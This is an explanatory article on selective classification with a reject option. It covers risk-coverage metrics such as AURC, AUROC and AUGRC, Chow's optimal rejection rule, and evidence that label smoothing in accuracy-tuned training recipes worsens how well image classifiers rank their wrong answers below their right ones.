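# Why training only for top-1 accuracy can leave a classifier unable to tell which of its answers are wrong

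## Accuracy, abstention and the ranking of errors

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object, or a scan as "tumour" or "no tumour". Classifiers are usually scored by top-1 accuracy, the share of inputs for which the highest-scoring class is correct.

A system that uses a classifier can often decline to answer. It can pass a doubtful case to a doctor, return control to the driver, or run a slower program. Researchers call this selective classification, or classification with a reject option, and have worked on it since the 1950s. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied it to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their system answered almost 60% of the images in ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. They guaranteed, with probability 99.9%, that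 the correct class would be missing from the system's five best guesses for at most 2% of the images it answered.

Abstaining on low-confidence answers helps only if the classifier assigns lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Top-1 accuracy does not measure this.

### From scores to a decision

A neural network for K classes ends in K raw numbers, one per class, called logits. Write them z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

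pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network predicts the class with the largest logit, which is also the class with the largest pₖ. That largest value is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

MSP = maxₖ pₖ

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the first class, with an MSP of 0.67. The MSP is the usual confidence score, but other functions of the logits, such as the gap between the two largest, can also be used.

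Training adjusts the network's weights so as to lower a loss. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class yᵢ of each example xᵢ, averaged over N training examples:

cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

In the three-class case, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The true probability of a class for a given input is how often that class would occur among cases with exactly that input. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that cross-entropy over the whole data distribution equals a constant plus a measure of the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, so it is lowest when the two agree.

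A selective classifier has a predictor h, a confidence score g and a threshold t. For an input x, it returns h(x) if g(x) ≥ t and abstains otherwise. The score g need not be a probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that abstention only requires softmax outputs to rank predictions correctly, whether or not they can be read as probabilities, which some researchers dispute.

Two quantities describe what happens at a given threshold. Let aᵢ be 1 if the system answers case i and 0 if it abstains, and let eᵢ be 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

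coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ

selective risk = Σᵢ aᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and should also lower the risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) shows this curve for a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes. The network erred on about 29% of images at full coverage, and on about 6% of the half in which it was most confident.

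### Ten predictions from two models

A model can be more accurate than another but worse at ranking its errors below its correct answers. In this example, two models each make ten predictions, listed here from most to least confident. Model A gets eight right, and its two errors are its most and least confident predictions. Model B gets seven right, and its three errors come last. The risk in each row is the selective risk if the system answers that case and every case above it.

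| Cases answered | Model A | Risk for A | Model B | Risk for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 100% | right | 0% |
| 2 | right | 50% | right | 0% |
| 3 | right | 33% | right | 0% |
| 4 | right | 25% | right | 0% |
| 5 | right | 20% | right | 0% |
| 6 | right | 17% | right | 0% |
| 7 | right | 14% | right | 0% |
| 8 | right | 12.5% | wrong | 12.5% |
| 9 | right | 11% | wrong | 22% |
| 10 | wrong | 20% | wrong | 30% |

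At full coverage, Model A errs on 20% of cases and Model B on 30%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick Model A. At half coverage, Model A still errs on 20% of the cases it answers, while Model B makes no errors. Their error rates are equal at 80% coverage. Model A is therefore better for a system that must answer 90% of cases, but Model B is much better for one that can abstain on 30%. If at most 5% of answers may be wrong, Model B can answer 70% of cases and Model A cannot answer any. Below 90% coverage, each further abstention makes Model A's remaining answers less reliable.

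### Putting a number on the curve

When someone has already fixed the acceptable error rate, the natural thing to report is the coverage available at that rate. Researchers who compare methods in general usually want one number for the whole curve. The most common is the area under it, the AURC. Write r(n) for the selective risk when the system answers the n most confident cases out of N:

AURC = (1/N) Σₙ r(n), for n from 1 to N

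Averaging the risk columns gives 0.30 for Model A and 0.06 for Model B, where lower is better. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) interpret this average as the expected risk when coverage is picked at random, with every level equally likely.

AURC mixes up how many errors a classifier makes with where those errors fall in its confidence ranking. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) illustrates this with two stock-market predictors. One is right 95% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every prediction. The other is right only 40% of the time, but assigns 0.6 to every correct prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one. An investor using the weaker predictor can trade on the 40% of stocks with confidence 0.6 and never lose. Yet the AURC, where lower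 is better, is 0.05 for the accurate predictor and about 0.23 for the weaker one.

One remedy is to compare each model with the best it could have done given its errors. A perfect ordering puts every error below every correct answer, and for a large test set with error rate R, Geifman and colleagues approximate its AURC by R + (1 − R) ln(1 − R). Subtracting that value from a model's AURC gives the excess AURC. But Galil and colleagues showed that the excess still moves with accuracy, and Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, therefore rescaled it. With Q for the AURC of the perfect ordering,

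normalised AURC = (AURC − Q) / (R − Q)

A perfect ordering scores 0, and a random one scores 1 because random abstention leaves the error rate at R at any coverage. In the example, moving Model A's two errors to the bottom would give Q = 0.031, so its normalised AURC is (0.303 − 0.031) / (0.2 − 0.031), or about 1.6, which is worse than random. Model B scores 0.

The AUROC disagrees about Model A. It leaves accuracy out and looks only at pairs of one correct and one wrong answer:

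AUROC = Pr[ g(correct answer) > g(wrong answer) ]

Model A has 8 × 2 = 16 such pairs. All eight correct answers rank above the error in last place, and none rank above the error in first place, so the AUROC is 8/16 = 0.5, no better than chance. Model B ranks the correct answer higher in all 21 of its pairs, so its AUROC is 1.0.

Whether Model A's order is no better than random or worse than random depends on how much a very confident error should count. In the AURC, an error at rank n adds to the selective risk of every list that includes it, and it adds most when the list is short. Its contribution is (1/N)(1/n + 1/(n+1) + … + 1/N). The error in first place contributes 0.29 of Model A's 0.30, and the error in last place contributes 0.01.

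Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard that weighting as a defect. Selective risk answers a question about a case that the system has already accepted. Someone judging the system as a whole wants to know how often any incoming case ends in an undetected error, so they count accepted errors as a share of all cases. The area under that curve is the AUGRC. With E(n) for the number of errors among the n most confident cases,

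AUGRC = (1/N) Σₙ E(n)/N, for n from 1 to N

This gives (9 × 1 + 2)/100 = 0.11 for Model A and (1 + 2 + 3)/100 = 0.06 for Model B. Model B still wins, by a much smaller margin, because an error in first place now costs ten times as much as one in last place, where the AURC made it twenty-nine times. For large test sets Traub and colleagues derive a formula that separates the two ingredients:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

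Here acc is the accuracy at full coverage. The result is half the probability that two cases drawn at random are either both errors, or one error and one correct answer with the error ranked higher. Raising accuracy at a fixed AUROC always lowers it, and so does raising AUROC at a fixed accuracy. (For the ten predictions the formula gives 0.10 and 0.045. The difference from 0.11 and 0.06 comes from having only ten cases, and it shrinks as the test set grows.)

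When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six real datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image set, the method with lower accuracy and poorer ranking got the better AURC. This happened because the other method made a few very confident errors, and the top four of its 446 errors did most of the harm to its AURC. The images behind the top errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which suggests that AURC can penalise a model for mistakes in the test set. Still, the heavy weight on confident errors has some justification, because someone who runs Model A at a very strict threshold will meet that first error.

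Tied confidence scores complicate the calculation of AURC. Softmax outputs are often exactly 0 or 1, and a threshold cannot separate cases with the same score. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes one AURC implementation that treated tied cases as separate decisions, which put them in an arbitrary order and added noise. Another let the risk fall to zero below the lowest coverage it could reach, which favoured methods with many ties at the highest confidence score.

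The remaining measure, expected calibration error or ECE, concerns the size of the confidence values. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b; Galil and colleagues use 15 bins. The ten-prediction table only ranks the predictions, so it does not determine either model's ECE. Of the stock predictors, the accurate one has a perfect ECE of 0 although it gives every answer the same confidence, and the weaker one has a poor ECE of 0.4 although its confidence completely separates right answers from wrong ones.

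### Why accuracy leaves the order free

Top-1 accuracy depends only on which logit is the largest for each case. Multiplying all the logits of a case by the same positive number does not change the prediction, but it can change the MSP. A factor close to zero pulls the MSP towards 1/K, and a very large factor pushes it towards 1. With a separate factor for each case, any classifier's predictions could be ranked by MSP in any order without changing its accuracy.

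If a classifier makes two errors in ten predictions, those errors can be placed in 45 ways in a ranking by confidence. Accuracy is 80% in every case, but the AUROC ranges from 0 to 1 and the AURC from 0.03 to 0.49.

Accuracy limits what abstention can achieve. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use the upper bound set by a perfect ordering, which ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. For a classifier with full-coverage accuracy a, the highest possible accuracy on the answered cases is 100% at any coverage up to a, and a divided by the coverage beyond that. Model A, with a full-coverage accuracy of 80%, could therefore have been right on every case it answered at 50% coverage. It was right on 80% of them, and the 20-point shortfall is due to its imperfect ordering. At 90% coverage the upper bound is 0.8/0.9, or 89%,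 and Model A reaches it.

In practice, networks train on cross-entropy rather than directly on accuracy, and cross-entropy depends on the probabilities the model assigns. If a model puts 0.99 on a wrong class, the correct class has at most 0.01 left, and the loss on that example is at least 4.6. This penalty is why ordinary networks rank their errors as well as they do.

But the loss is only one part of a training recipe, which also covers labels, data augmentation, schedule, regularisation and the choice of checkpoint. People choose a recipe by trying many and comparing the results, usually by accuracy on validation data. Xia and colleagues describe the recipes behind torchvision and timm, two widely used libraries of pretrained models, as "optimised for top-1 accuracy". Cattelan and Silva observe more generally that engineers often tune modern classifiers for validation accuracy when they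 could tune for validation likelihood. Selecting on accuracy favours a model at 80.1% over one at 80.0%, regardless of how well each model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A recipe can also change the loss itself. Label smoothing, for example, moves a small share of each training label's probability from the correct class to all classes equally. It is so common on ImageNet that, according to Xia and colleagues, researchers sometimes use it without mentioning it in their papers.

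So selection by accuracy doesn't directly favor models that rank their errors well, but it doesn't necessarily make the ranking worse. Rabanser and Papernot note that a model whose probabilities are closer to the true ones also tends to rank its answers better, and a more accurate recipe may well bring them closer. Only measurements can show whether accuracy-tuned recipes worsen the ranking in practice.

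### Chow's rule

The perfect ordering is a harsh standard because it requires knowing which answers turned out to be wrong. Suppose ten patients have identical scans and nine of them have the disease. The best answer is "disease" for all ten. One of those answers will be wrong, and no score computed from the scan can identify which. A fairer standard orders the cases by the true probability that the model's answer is correct. Rabanser and Papernot use this standard to define ranking error as the accuracy lost, at a given coverage, by answering the cases the model scores highest instead of those most likely to be answered correctly.

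The information theorist C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when the MSP meets that standard. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of c, between 0 and 1, then answering with a class whose true probability is p has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is less than c, which means when p is greater than 1 − c. If the model's probabilities equal the true ones, p is the MSP, and no other rule based on the same input has a lower expected loss than thresholding the MSP at 1 − c.

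Franc and colleagues proved that the result also holds without a set penalty for abstention. They considered two other problems, maximizing coverage while keeping selective risk under a cap and minimizing selective risk while reaching a minimum coverage. In all three problems, an optimal system predicts the class with the lowest expected loss and accepts the prediction if that loss is below a threshold, with a random draw, if necessary, for cases exactly on it.

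Suppose a rule answers a case where the classifier has a 70% chance of being right and abstains on an equally common case where it has a 90% chance. Swapping the two lowers the risk without changing coverage. A rule that no such swap can improve must therefore answer every case with p above some threshold and none below it. This holds even for a mediocre classifier, provided p is the true probability that the classifier's own answer is correct.

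Franc and colleagues also point out that the score need not equal p, as long as it puts the cases in the same order. Xia and colleagues give the extreme example of raising every true maximum probability to the power of 1,000. The resulting numbers are absurd as probabilities, but the selective classifier stays optimal. The same is true for any increasing function, provided it is applied to every case.

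If ranking answers by maximum softmax probability (MSP) does worse than ranking them by their true chance of being right, the model's probabilities must be wrong in a way that differs between cases. For example, if two answers have true chances of 0.9 and 0.7, a model that assigns them 0.8 and 0.6 underestimates both but still ranks them correctly. A model that assigns them 0.75 and 0.85 underestimates the safer answer and overestimates the riskier one, so a threshold of 0.8 accepts the riskier answer and rejects the safer one.

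This distortion shows up over many cases, when answers with higher MSPs are right less often than answers with lower ones. A single confident error doesn't prove it. Even a model whose probabilities are exactly right will be wrong on about one in a hundred of the answers it gives at 0.99, and Model A made only ten predictions, so its error may be due to chance.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. This can help when the errors in the probabilities depend on the predicted class. If a model is overconfident when it predicts "wolf" and underconfident when it predicts "husky", a stricter threshold for wolves will correct much of the problem. But it can't correct the order of two pictures that are both labelled "wolf"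 when the model gives higher confidence to the one that is more likely to be a husky.

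## The view that accuracy-tuned training damages the ranking of errors

Xia and colleagues warn that "only optimising for accuracy may result in negative downstream consequences". They worry that an engineer who keeps whatever raises top-1 accuracy will sometimes keep a technique that also makes a network's errors harder to tell apart from its correct answers, and won't notice unless someone checks the ranking. The evidence comes partly from surveys of finished models, which are broad but hard to interpret, and partly from experiments that change a single training choice.

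### A survey of 523 pretrained models

Galil and colleagues evaluated 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from torchvision and timm, using the MSP as each model's confidence score. They compared the models mainly by AUROC and by the coverage each achieved at a required accuracy, because AURC depends heavily on how many errors a model makes. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85.

EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, had the lowest AUROC. *EfficientNetV2* (Tan and Le, 2021) reported a top-1 accuracy of 87.3% for it. With a perfect ordering, a model that accurate could answer about 92% of images and be right on 95% of those. But Galil and colleagues found no coverage at which EfficientNet-V2-XL got above 95%, so at least 250 of its 5,000 most confident answers on the 50,000-image ImageNet validation set were wrong.

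They compared EfficientNet-V2-XL with ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. SAM stands for sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that looks for weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss. ViT-B/32-SAM is less accurate overall and has a worse AURC, yet its selective accuracy stayed above 95% at every coverage below 50%. EfficientNet-V2-XL is still the better choice for a system that must answer nearly every case, but it can't meet the requirements of one that can hand half its cases to a person and needs 95% accuracy on the rest.

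The best models in the survey were also ViTs. One was right on 99% of its answers at 47% coverage, and on 95% at 80% coverage. No other type of model could cover more than 30% of the images at 99% accuracy. More training data doesn't seem to explain this. Plex L is a modified ViT pretrained on four billion images and built partly to give good uncertainty estimates. Its AUROC is 0.877, which is lower than that of eighteen ViTs pretrained on the far smaller ImageNet-21k, including two small ones.

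AUROC can rise even when accuracy falls. If a network's least confident correct answers became errors and their confidence scores stayed the same, AUROC would usually rise, because the new errors would already be at the bottom of the ranking. Galil and colleagues reply that real networks don't change in this way. Across the 523 models in their survey, the Spearman correlation between AUROC and accuracy, which compares two orderings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. In any case, EfficientNet-V2-XL's failure to reach 95% doesn't depend on AUROC.

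The correlation of 0.03 is also evidence against the view that accuracy generally comes at the expense of ranking, since the correlation would then be clearly negative. But the correlation within individual model families varies widely, as the table shows for some of the larger ones. XCiT is a variant of the vision transformer, and ResNet is a long-established family of convolutional networks.

| Family | Number of models | Correlation of AUROC with accuracy |
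|---|---|---|
| ViT, the recipes that ranked best | 31 | 0.84 |
| ViT, other recipes | 26 | 0.23 |
| XCiT, with distillation | 28 | 0.60 |
| XCiT, without distillation | 28 | −0.68 |
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 |

Three smaller families reach 1, though two of them have only four models each. The EfficientNetV2 figure fits the view, because the family's more accurate models are worse at ranking their errors. However, Tan and Le gave their larger models stronger dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), stronger data augmentation and more mixup. Size, accuracy and regularisation rise together in that family, so a correlation can't separate their effects.

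### Pairs of models

A ViT and an EfficientNet differ in many ways, so Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of models with the same architecture, only one of which had received some extra treatment in training. The treatments were knowledge distillation, training on adversarial examples, pretraining on ImageNet-21k, and several ways of learning from weakly labeled or unlabeled images.

Distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the class probabilities that a teacher network gives to each image, raised AUROC in almost every pair and had the largest median gain. Students improved even when the teacher had a much worse AUROC and ECE. In one group of pairs, the student was a pruned version of the teacher, with part of the network removed. These students did better than their teachers, though they tended to gain in either ranking or calibration, not both. Pruning without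 distillation brought no improvement.

So distillation, which engineers often use to make a small network more accurate, can also improve its ranking of errors. Like label smoothing, distillation uses soft labels, but the teacher's probabilities differ from image to image, while smoothing always spreads the same share over the same classes.

Pretraining fits the view better. ImageNet-21k has about 13 million images in 21,841 classes. Tan and Le found that pretraining on it raised the accuracy of their EfficientNetV2-L from 85.7% to 86.8%, so someone judging by accuracy alone would have kept the pretraining. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models, including some EfficientNetV2s, and found that the same pretraining slightly improved ECE but lowered AUROC.

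Eight of the pairs differ in more than pretraining, although Galil and colleagues describe it as the only difference. These pairs come from DeiT III, a recipe for training ViTs. According to the paper's hyperparameter table, the pretrained models used label smoothing, ordinary cross-entropy and no mixup, while the others used no label smoothing, binary cross-entropy and strong mixup. The pretrained models had a slightly higher AUROC, by 0.16 on a scale of 100, but pretraining may not be the cause.

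### Changing only the smoothing

To isolate one ingredient, someone has to train the models. Xia and colleagues did this for label smoothing. Fei Zhu and colleagues had already noticed that smoothing hurt selective classification, but only in convolutional networks and at a single strength. Xia and colleagues varied the strength, written α, and held the rest of the recipe fixed. With K classes, the smoothed label is

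correct class: 1 − α + α/K

every other class: α/K

With α = 0.1 and a thousand classes, the correct class gets a target probability of 0.9001 and each other class gets 0.0001. Setting α to zero gives ordinary cross-entropy.

They trained ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S-16, on ImageNet with no smoothing and with α at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They also trained DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, to assign a class such as "road" or "sidewalk" to every pixel. They deliberately kept the training recipes simple, augmenting the data only with random cropping and flipping, plus some colour changes for the street scenes. ViTs usually need heavier augmentation to become accurate when trained on ImageNet alone, so they used the SAM optimiser for ViT-S-16 instead.

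They left out mixup, as well as CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and divides the label between the two classes. Both are common in public recipes but change the training labels. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog already has a soft label, and if smoothing softened it further, the experiment would no longer isolate the effect of smoothing. On ImageNet they also kept the last checkpoint of every run rather than the best one, so selection by accuracy didn't affect the results.

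In tests of the ImageNet models on 40,000 images, smoothing slightly lowered the error rate at full and high coverage. As coverage fell, the smoothed models soon became worse than the unsmoothed ones, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. The pattern held for both kinds of network on ImageNet and for the street scenes.

The damage is greatest where the error limit is strict. When Xia and colleagues allowed only 1% of answers to be wrong, all the smoothed ImageNet models had close to zero coverage. At 10% coverage a model gives 4,000 answers, and a 1% limit allows 40 errors, so each smoothed model must have made more than 40 errors among the 4,000 answers it was most confident about. That is too many for a few mislabelled images to explain. Xia and colleagues suggest that smoothing holds down the largest logit more when an answer is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong.

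In one of the street scenes, for example, the smoothed and unsmoothed models both labelled a stretch of sidewalk as road. The unsmoothed model gave those pixels low confidence compared with the rest of its predictions, so a threshold could have caught them, but the smoothed model ranked them among its most confident predictions.

The choice of the MSP as the score doesn't explain this. Xia and colleagues repeated the ImageNet analysis with two other scores computed from the softmax probabilities: the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, and a score based on the sum of their squares. Smoothing hurt both in much the same way. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because they retrained their models with new random seeds and data splits before the final version of the paper and mention only slight differences from the earlier results.

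They also ran smaller tests to see whether the effect holds more widely. They trained a DenseNet (a convolutional network in which each layer passes its output to many later ones) on CIFAR-100. Smoothing again harmed the ranking, and this time it didn't improve accuracy.

Xia and colleagues set α to 0.6 in the tests on tables and text, which had only two classes, so the target was 0.7 for the correct class and 0.3 for the other. One table recorded a bank's marketing calls and the other, visits by online shoppers. On both, small networks trained with and without smoothing were about equally accurate, but the smoothed ones had the worse AURC. The gap was smaller than for images, and Xia and colleagues suspect this is because such data are easier to fit, though they had already cut the training set to a fifth of each table to make the task harder. They also caution that the networks made so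 few errors that the risk-coverage curves are imprecise, and that another random start might give a different result. On film reviews, smoothing lowered the overall error rate of an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, but raised the error rate among its most confident answers.

The effect can occur outside images, but these tests used an α of 0.6, far above the 0.1 that is usual in public recipes. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary smoothing would produce the effect there. The evidence is much stronger for ImageNet, where an α of 0.1 eliminated nearly all coverage at the 1% limit.

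### How smoothing became a default

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in a 2016 paper on the Inception networks. It takes almost no work to add and often raises accuracy a little, which is reason enough for someone tuning an ImageNet model to use it.

The EfficientNet papers show how tuning of this kind works. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, state their aim as a formal problem, which is to maximise accuracy within a given budget of memory and computation. For the second generation, Tan and Le let a search program sample up to 1,000 network designs and train each for about ten epochs, or passes through the data. The program scored a design by

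A × S^(−0.07) × P^(−0.05)

where A is accuracy, S is the time a training step takes and P is the number of parameters. The small negative exponents mildly penalise slow and large networks. Nothing in the score depends on confidence. Tan and Le also set aside 25,000 training images to check accuracy while they tuned the hyperparameters, and used the same images to decide when to stop training.

Neither paper mentions label smoothing, though both describe their training in detail. The 2019 paper, for example, lists the optimiser, weight decay, activation function, augmentation method and dropout rates. Xia and colleagues found the smoothing in the published code, and cite the line for each paper. They also point to it in the public code for DeiT (an earlier recipe from the makers of DeiT III), both versions of the Swin transformer, the convolutional network ConvNeXt and various torchvision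 models. DeiT and ConvNeXt combine it with mixup. The list isn't exhaustive, because they didn't search the recipe of every model in the published surveys.

This matters to anyone who downloads a model for a system that will abstain. They may read the paper carefully and still not learn that the model was trained with smoothing.

### From the experiment to the public models

Because smoothing harms the ranking in a controlled experiment, and many of the public models that rank their errors badly were trained with it, Xia and colleagues infer that it may partly explain the poor results of strong classifiers in the surveys. Their test of logit normalisation, which divides each case's logits by their norm after training, also supports this inference. It greatly improved their smoothed models and did almost nothing for the unsmoothed ones. Cattelan and Silva had found that it also improves the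 AURC of the public models on the list, as one would expect if smoothing had damaged them.

But nobody in these studies retrained a public model without smoothing. EfficientNet-V2-XL differs from ViT-B/32-SAM in architecture, size, optimiser, augmentation and pretraining, so we can't attribute its whole deficit to smoothing.

The same ViT architecture can give good or mediocre rankings of errors, depending on the training recipe. *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022), an earlier version of the survey that covered 484 models, credited the architecture itself with the good ranking, because ViTs trained with SAM ranked their errors well without pretraining or strong augmentation. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv then looked at more training recipes, and by 2023 it was clear that many ViTs rank their errors no better than other networks do. This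 supports the view that training matters, but it doesn't identify which part of the recipe is responsible.

Galil and colleagues tried to find it by comparing seven training recipes for ViTs. Three produced top-ranking models: the original ViT recipe, a later one with more regularisation, and one that used SAM. The table shows a few of the settings they list.

| Recipe | Label smoothing | CutMix | Dropout | Batch size | Top ranking |
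|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 0.1 | no | yes | 4096 | yes |
| ViT with more regularisation | 0.1 | no | yes | 4096 | yes |
| ViT with SAM | 0.1 | no | yes | 4096 | yes |
| DeiT | 0.1 | yes | no | 1024 | no |
| DeiT III | none | yes | no | 2048 | no |
| DeiT III, pretrained | 0.1 | yes | no | 2048 | no |
| torchvision | 0.11 | yes | no | 512 | no |

They found no clear cause. Pretraining, the optimiser and the learning rate didn't separate the good recipes from the rest. The only possible cause left was the batch size, the number of images the network processes before each update of its weights, and they doubted that doubling it could matter so much. They dismissed advanced augmentation because the good recipes mostly did without it. That rules it out as the source of the good ranking, but it could still damage the ranking in the other four. CutMix, dropout, batch size and the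 length of the warm-up at the start of training each perfectly separate the three good recipes from the other four. With only seven recipes and this many settings, several were bound to match the result by chance.

Label smoothing appears harmless in these figures, since all three good recipes use it and the one recipe without it is among the weaker four. Xia and colleagues dispute the figures. They checked the original papers and the public code for the three good recipes and found no confirmation that any of them used label smoothing. If they are right, the good recipes had no smoothing and three of the four weaker ones did, which fits their explanation. The exception would be DeiT III without pretraining, though it uses both mixup and CutMix, which alter the labels in other ways. If the published table is right, these ViTs outranked every other model in the survey despite smoothing at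 0.1, and something else in their training must have outweighed its effect.

The closest test of this is the ViT-S-16 that Xia and colleagues trained with the same optimiser as ViT-B/32-SAM. With label smoothing of 0.1, it could answer almost no inputs while keeping its error rate within 1%. That makes it harder to believe that a smoothed ViT would have ranked first, although the strongest ViTs in the survey were larger and most of them were pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

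## How label smoothing disturbs the ranking

Label smoothing does harm by changing how a model's predictions are ordered by confidence, an effect Xia and colleagues measured in their own networks. It also lowers the model's confidence in general, but a system that abstains could cope with that by using a lower threshold. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found a similar harm in *probly*, a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods. They measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of cases rejected, where higher is better. Smoothing reduced it from 0.927 to 0.905 on ImageNet and from 0.993 to 0.979 on CIFAR-10.

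Xia and colleagues explain how label smoothing damages the ranking by comparing how ordinary and smoothed labels affect a network's logits during training. Their algebra is short and leaves some questions open.

### The smoothed loss

An ordinary training label is called "one-hot" because it gives 1 to the correct class and 0 to the rest. If yₖ is the value it gives to class k, the smoothed label is

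sₖ = (1 − α)yₖ + α/K

The network then trains on the cross-entropy with that target:

smoothed loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ sᵢₖ log pₖ(xᵢ)

Here pₖ(xᵢ) is the model's probability for class k on example i. Multiplying out the target splits the loss into two parts:

smoothed loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy + α × (1/N) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ [−log pₖ(xᵢ)]

The first part is the usual loss with a smaller weight. The second does not depend on the label and is lowest when the model gives every class the same probability, so it penalizes any confident prediction, whether it is right or wrong.

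In the three-class example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, ordinary cross-entropy gives a loss of 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Label smoothing with α = 0.1 changes these to 0.51 and 2.31, slightly raising the loss for a right answer and lowering it for a wrong one. The wrong answer still has a much higher loss, so this doesn't yet show that smoothing will make the ranking worse.

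Engineers also used label smoothing in speech recognition and machine translation. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) remarked in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that people knew little about why and when it should work.

### Why a perfect fit would keep the order

Write πₖ for the true probability of class k given an input, and keep pₖ for the model's probability. Over many cases with the same input, one-hot labels average out to πₖ. Smoothed labels average out to

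(1 − α)πₖ + α/K

A model that minimises the smoothed loss over the whole data distribution gives exactly these probabilities. With α = 0.1 and K = 1000, a true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.8551, and one of 0.40 becomes 0.3601. A higher true probability always gives a higher smoothed one, so the ranking of answers does not change. Chow's rule requires only the correct ranking, so a perfectly fitted smoothed model would abstain as well as a perfectly fitted ordinary one.

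One could even recover the true probabilities from the smoothed ones by subtracting α/K and dividing by 1 − α. Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023), in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, take a similar view of smoothing in logistic regression, a simple two-class model. They treat it as a different loss that can still yield a consistent estimator, meaning one that approaches the true probabilities as the data grow. They also study a modified version that doesn't squeeze the logits. Stronger smoothing makes the model more robust if its form is wrong, but if its form is right, the model needs more data for the same precision.

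Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, describe a case where smoothing does no harm. They study linear classifiers with two classes, which compute a single logit as a weighted sum of the input's features. For Gaussian data, they prove that training with any amount of smoothing points the weights in the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups. Such a classifier's confidence depends on how far the logit is from zero. Rescaling the weights changes all the confidences but not their order, so only the direction matters for abstention. If the two classes are equally common, have the same spread and are mirror images of each other, Fisher's direction ranks the answers by their true probability of being correct.

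Real networks don't fit their data perfectly. They have limited data and training time, and they learn some kinds of image much better than others. The formula for the smoothed target describes where training would end with a perfect fit, but two images can be at different distances from that point when training stops. Xia and colleagues therefore looked at how smoothing changes the gradient on each logit during training.

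### The extra push on the largest logit

A logit's gradient measures how much the loss rises when that logit goes up slightly. Training lowers the logit when its gradient is positive and raises it when its gradient is negative.

For a single input, the cross-entropy averaged over its possible labels is −Σₖ πₖ log pₖ. Since log pₖ equals zₖ minus the logarithm of Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the true probabilities add up to 1, this is the same as

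log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σₖ πₖzₖ

The derivative of the first term with respect to zₖ is the softmax probability pₖ, and the derivative of the second is −πₖ. So the two gradients are

cross-entropy: pₖ − πₖ

smoothed loss: pₖ − [(1 − α)πₖ + α/K]

Subtracting the first from the second gives the contribution of smoothing:

απₖ − α/K

The model's own probability cancels out. The term −α/K is the same for every class, so it raises all the logits equally and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The remaining term pushes each class's logit down in proportion to that class's true probability.

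For the predicted class, the true probability is 1 − P_error, where P_error is the chance that the prediction is wrong. The extra push on the largest logit is therefore

α(1 − P_error) − α/K

This effect is largest when the prediction is almost certainly right. Suppose a network gives an MSP of 0.8 to its predictions on two images, again with α = 0.1 and K = 1000. The predicted class has a true probability of 0.95 on one image and 0.40 on the other.

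| | Likelier answer | Riskier answer |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| True probability of the predicted class | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Gradient with cross-entropy | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| Gradient with smoothing | −0.0551 | 0.4399 |
| Extra downward push from smoothing | 0.0949 | 0.0399 |

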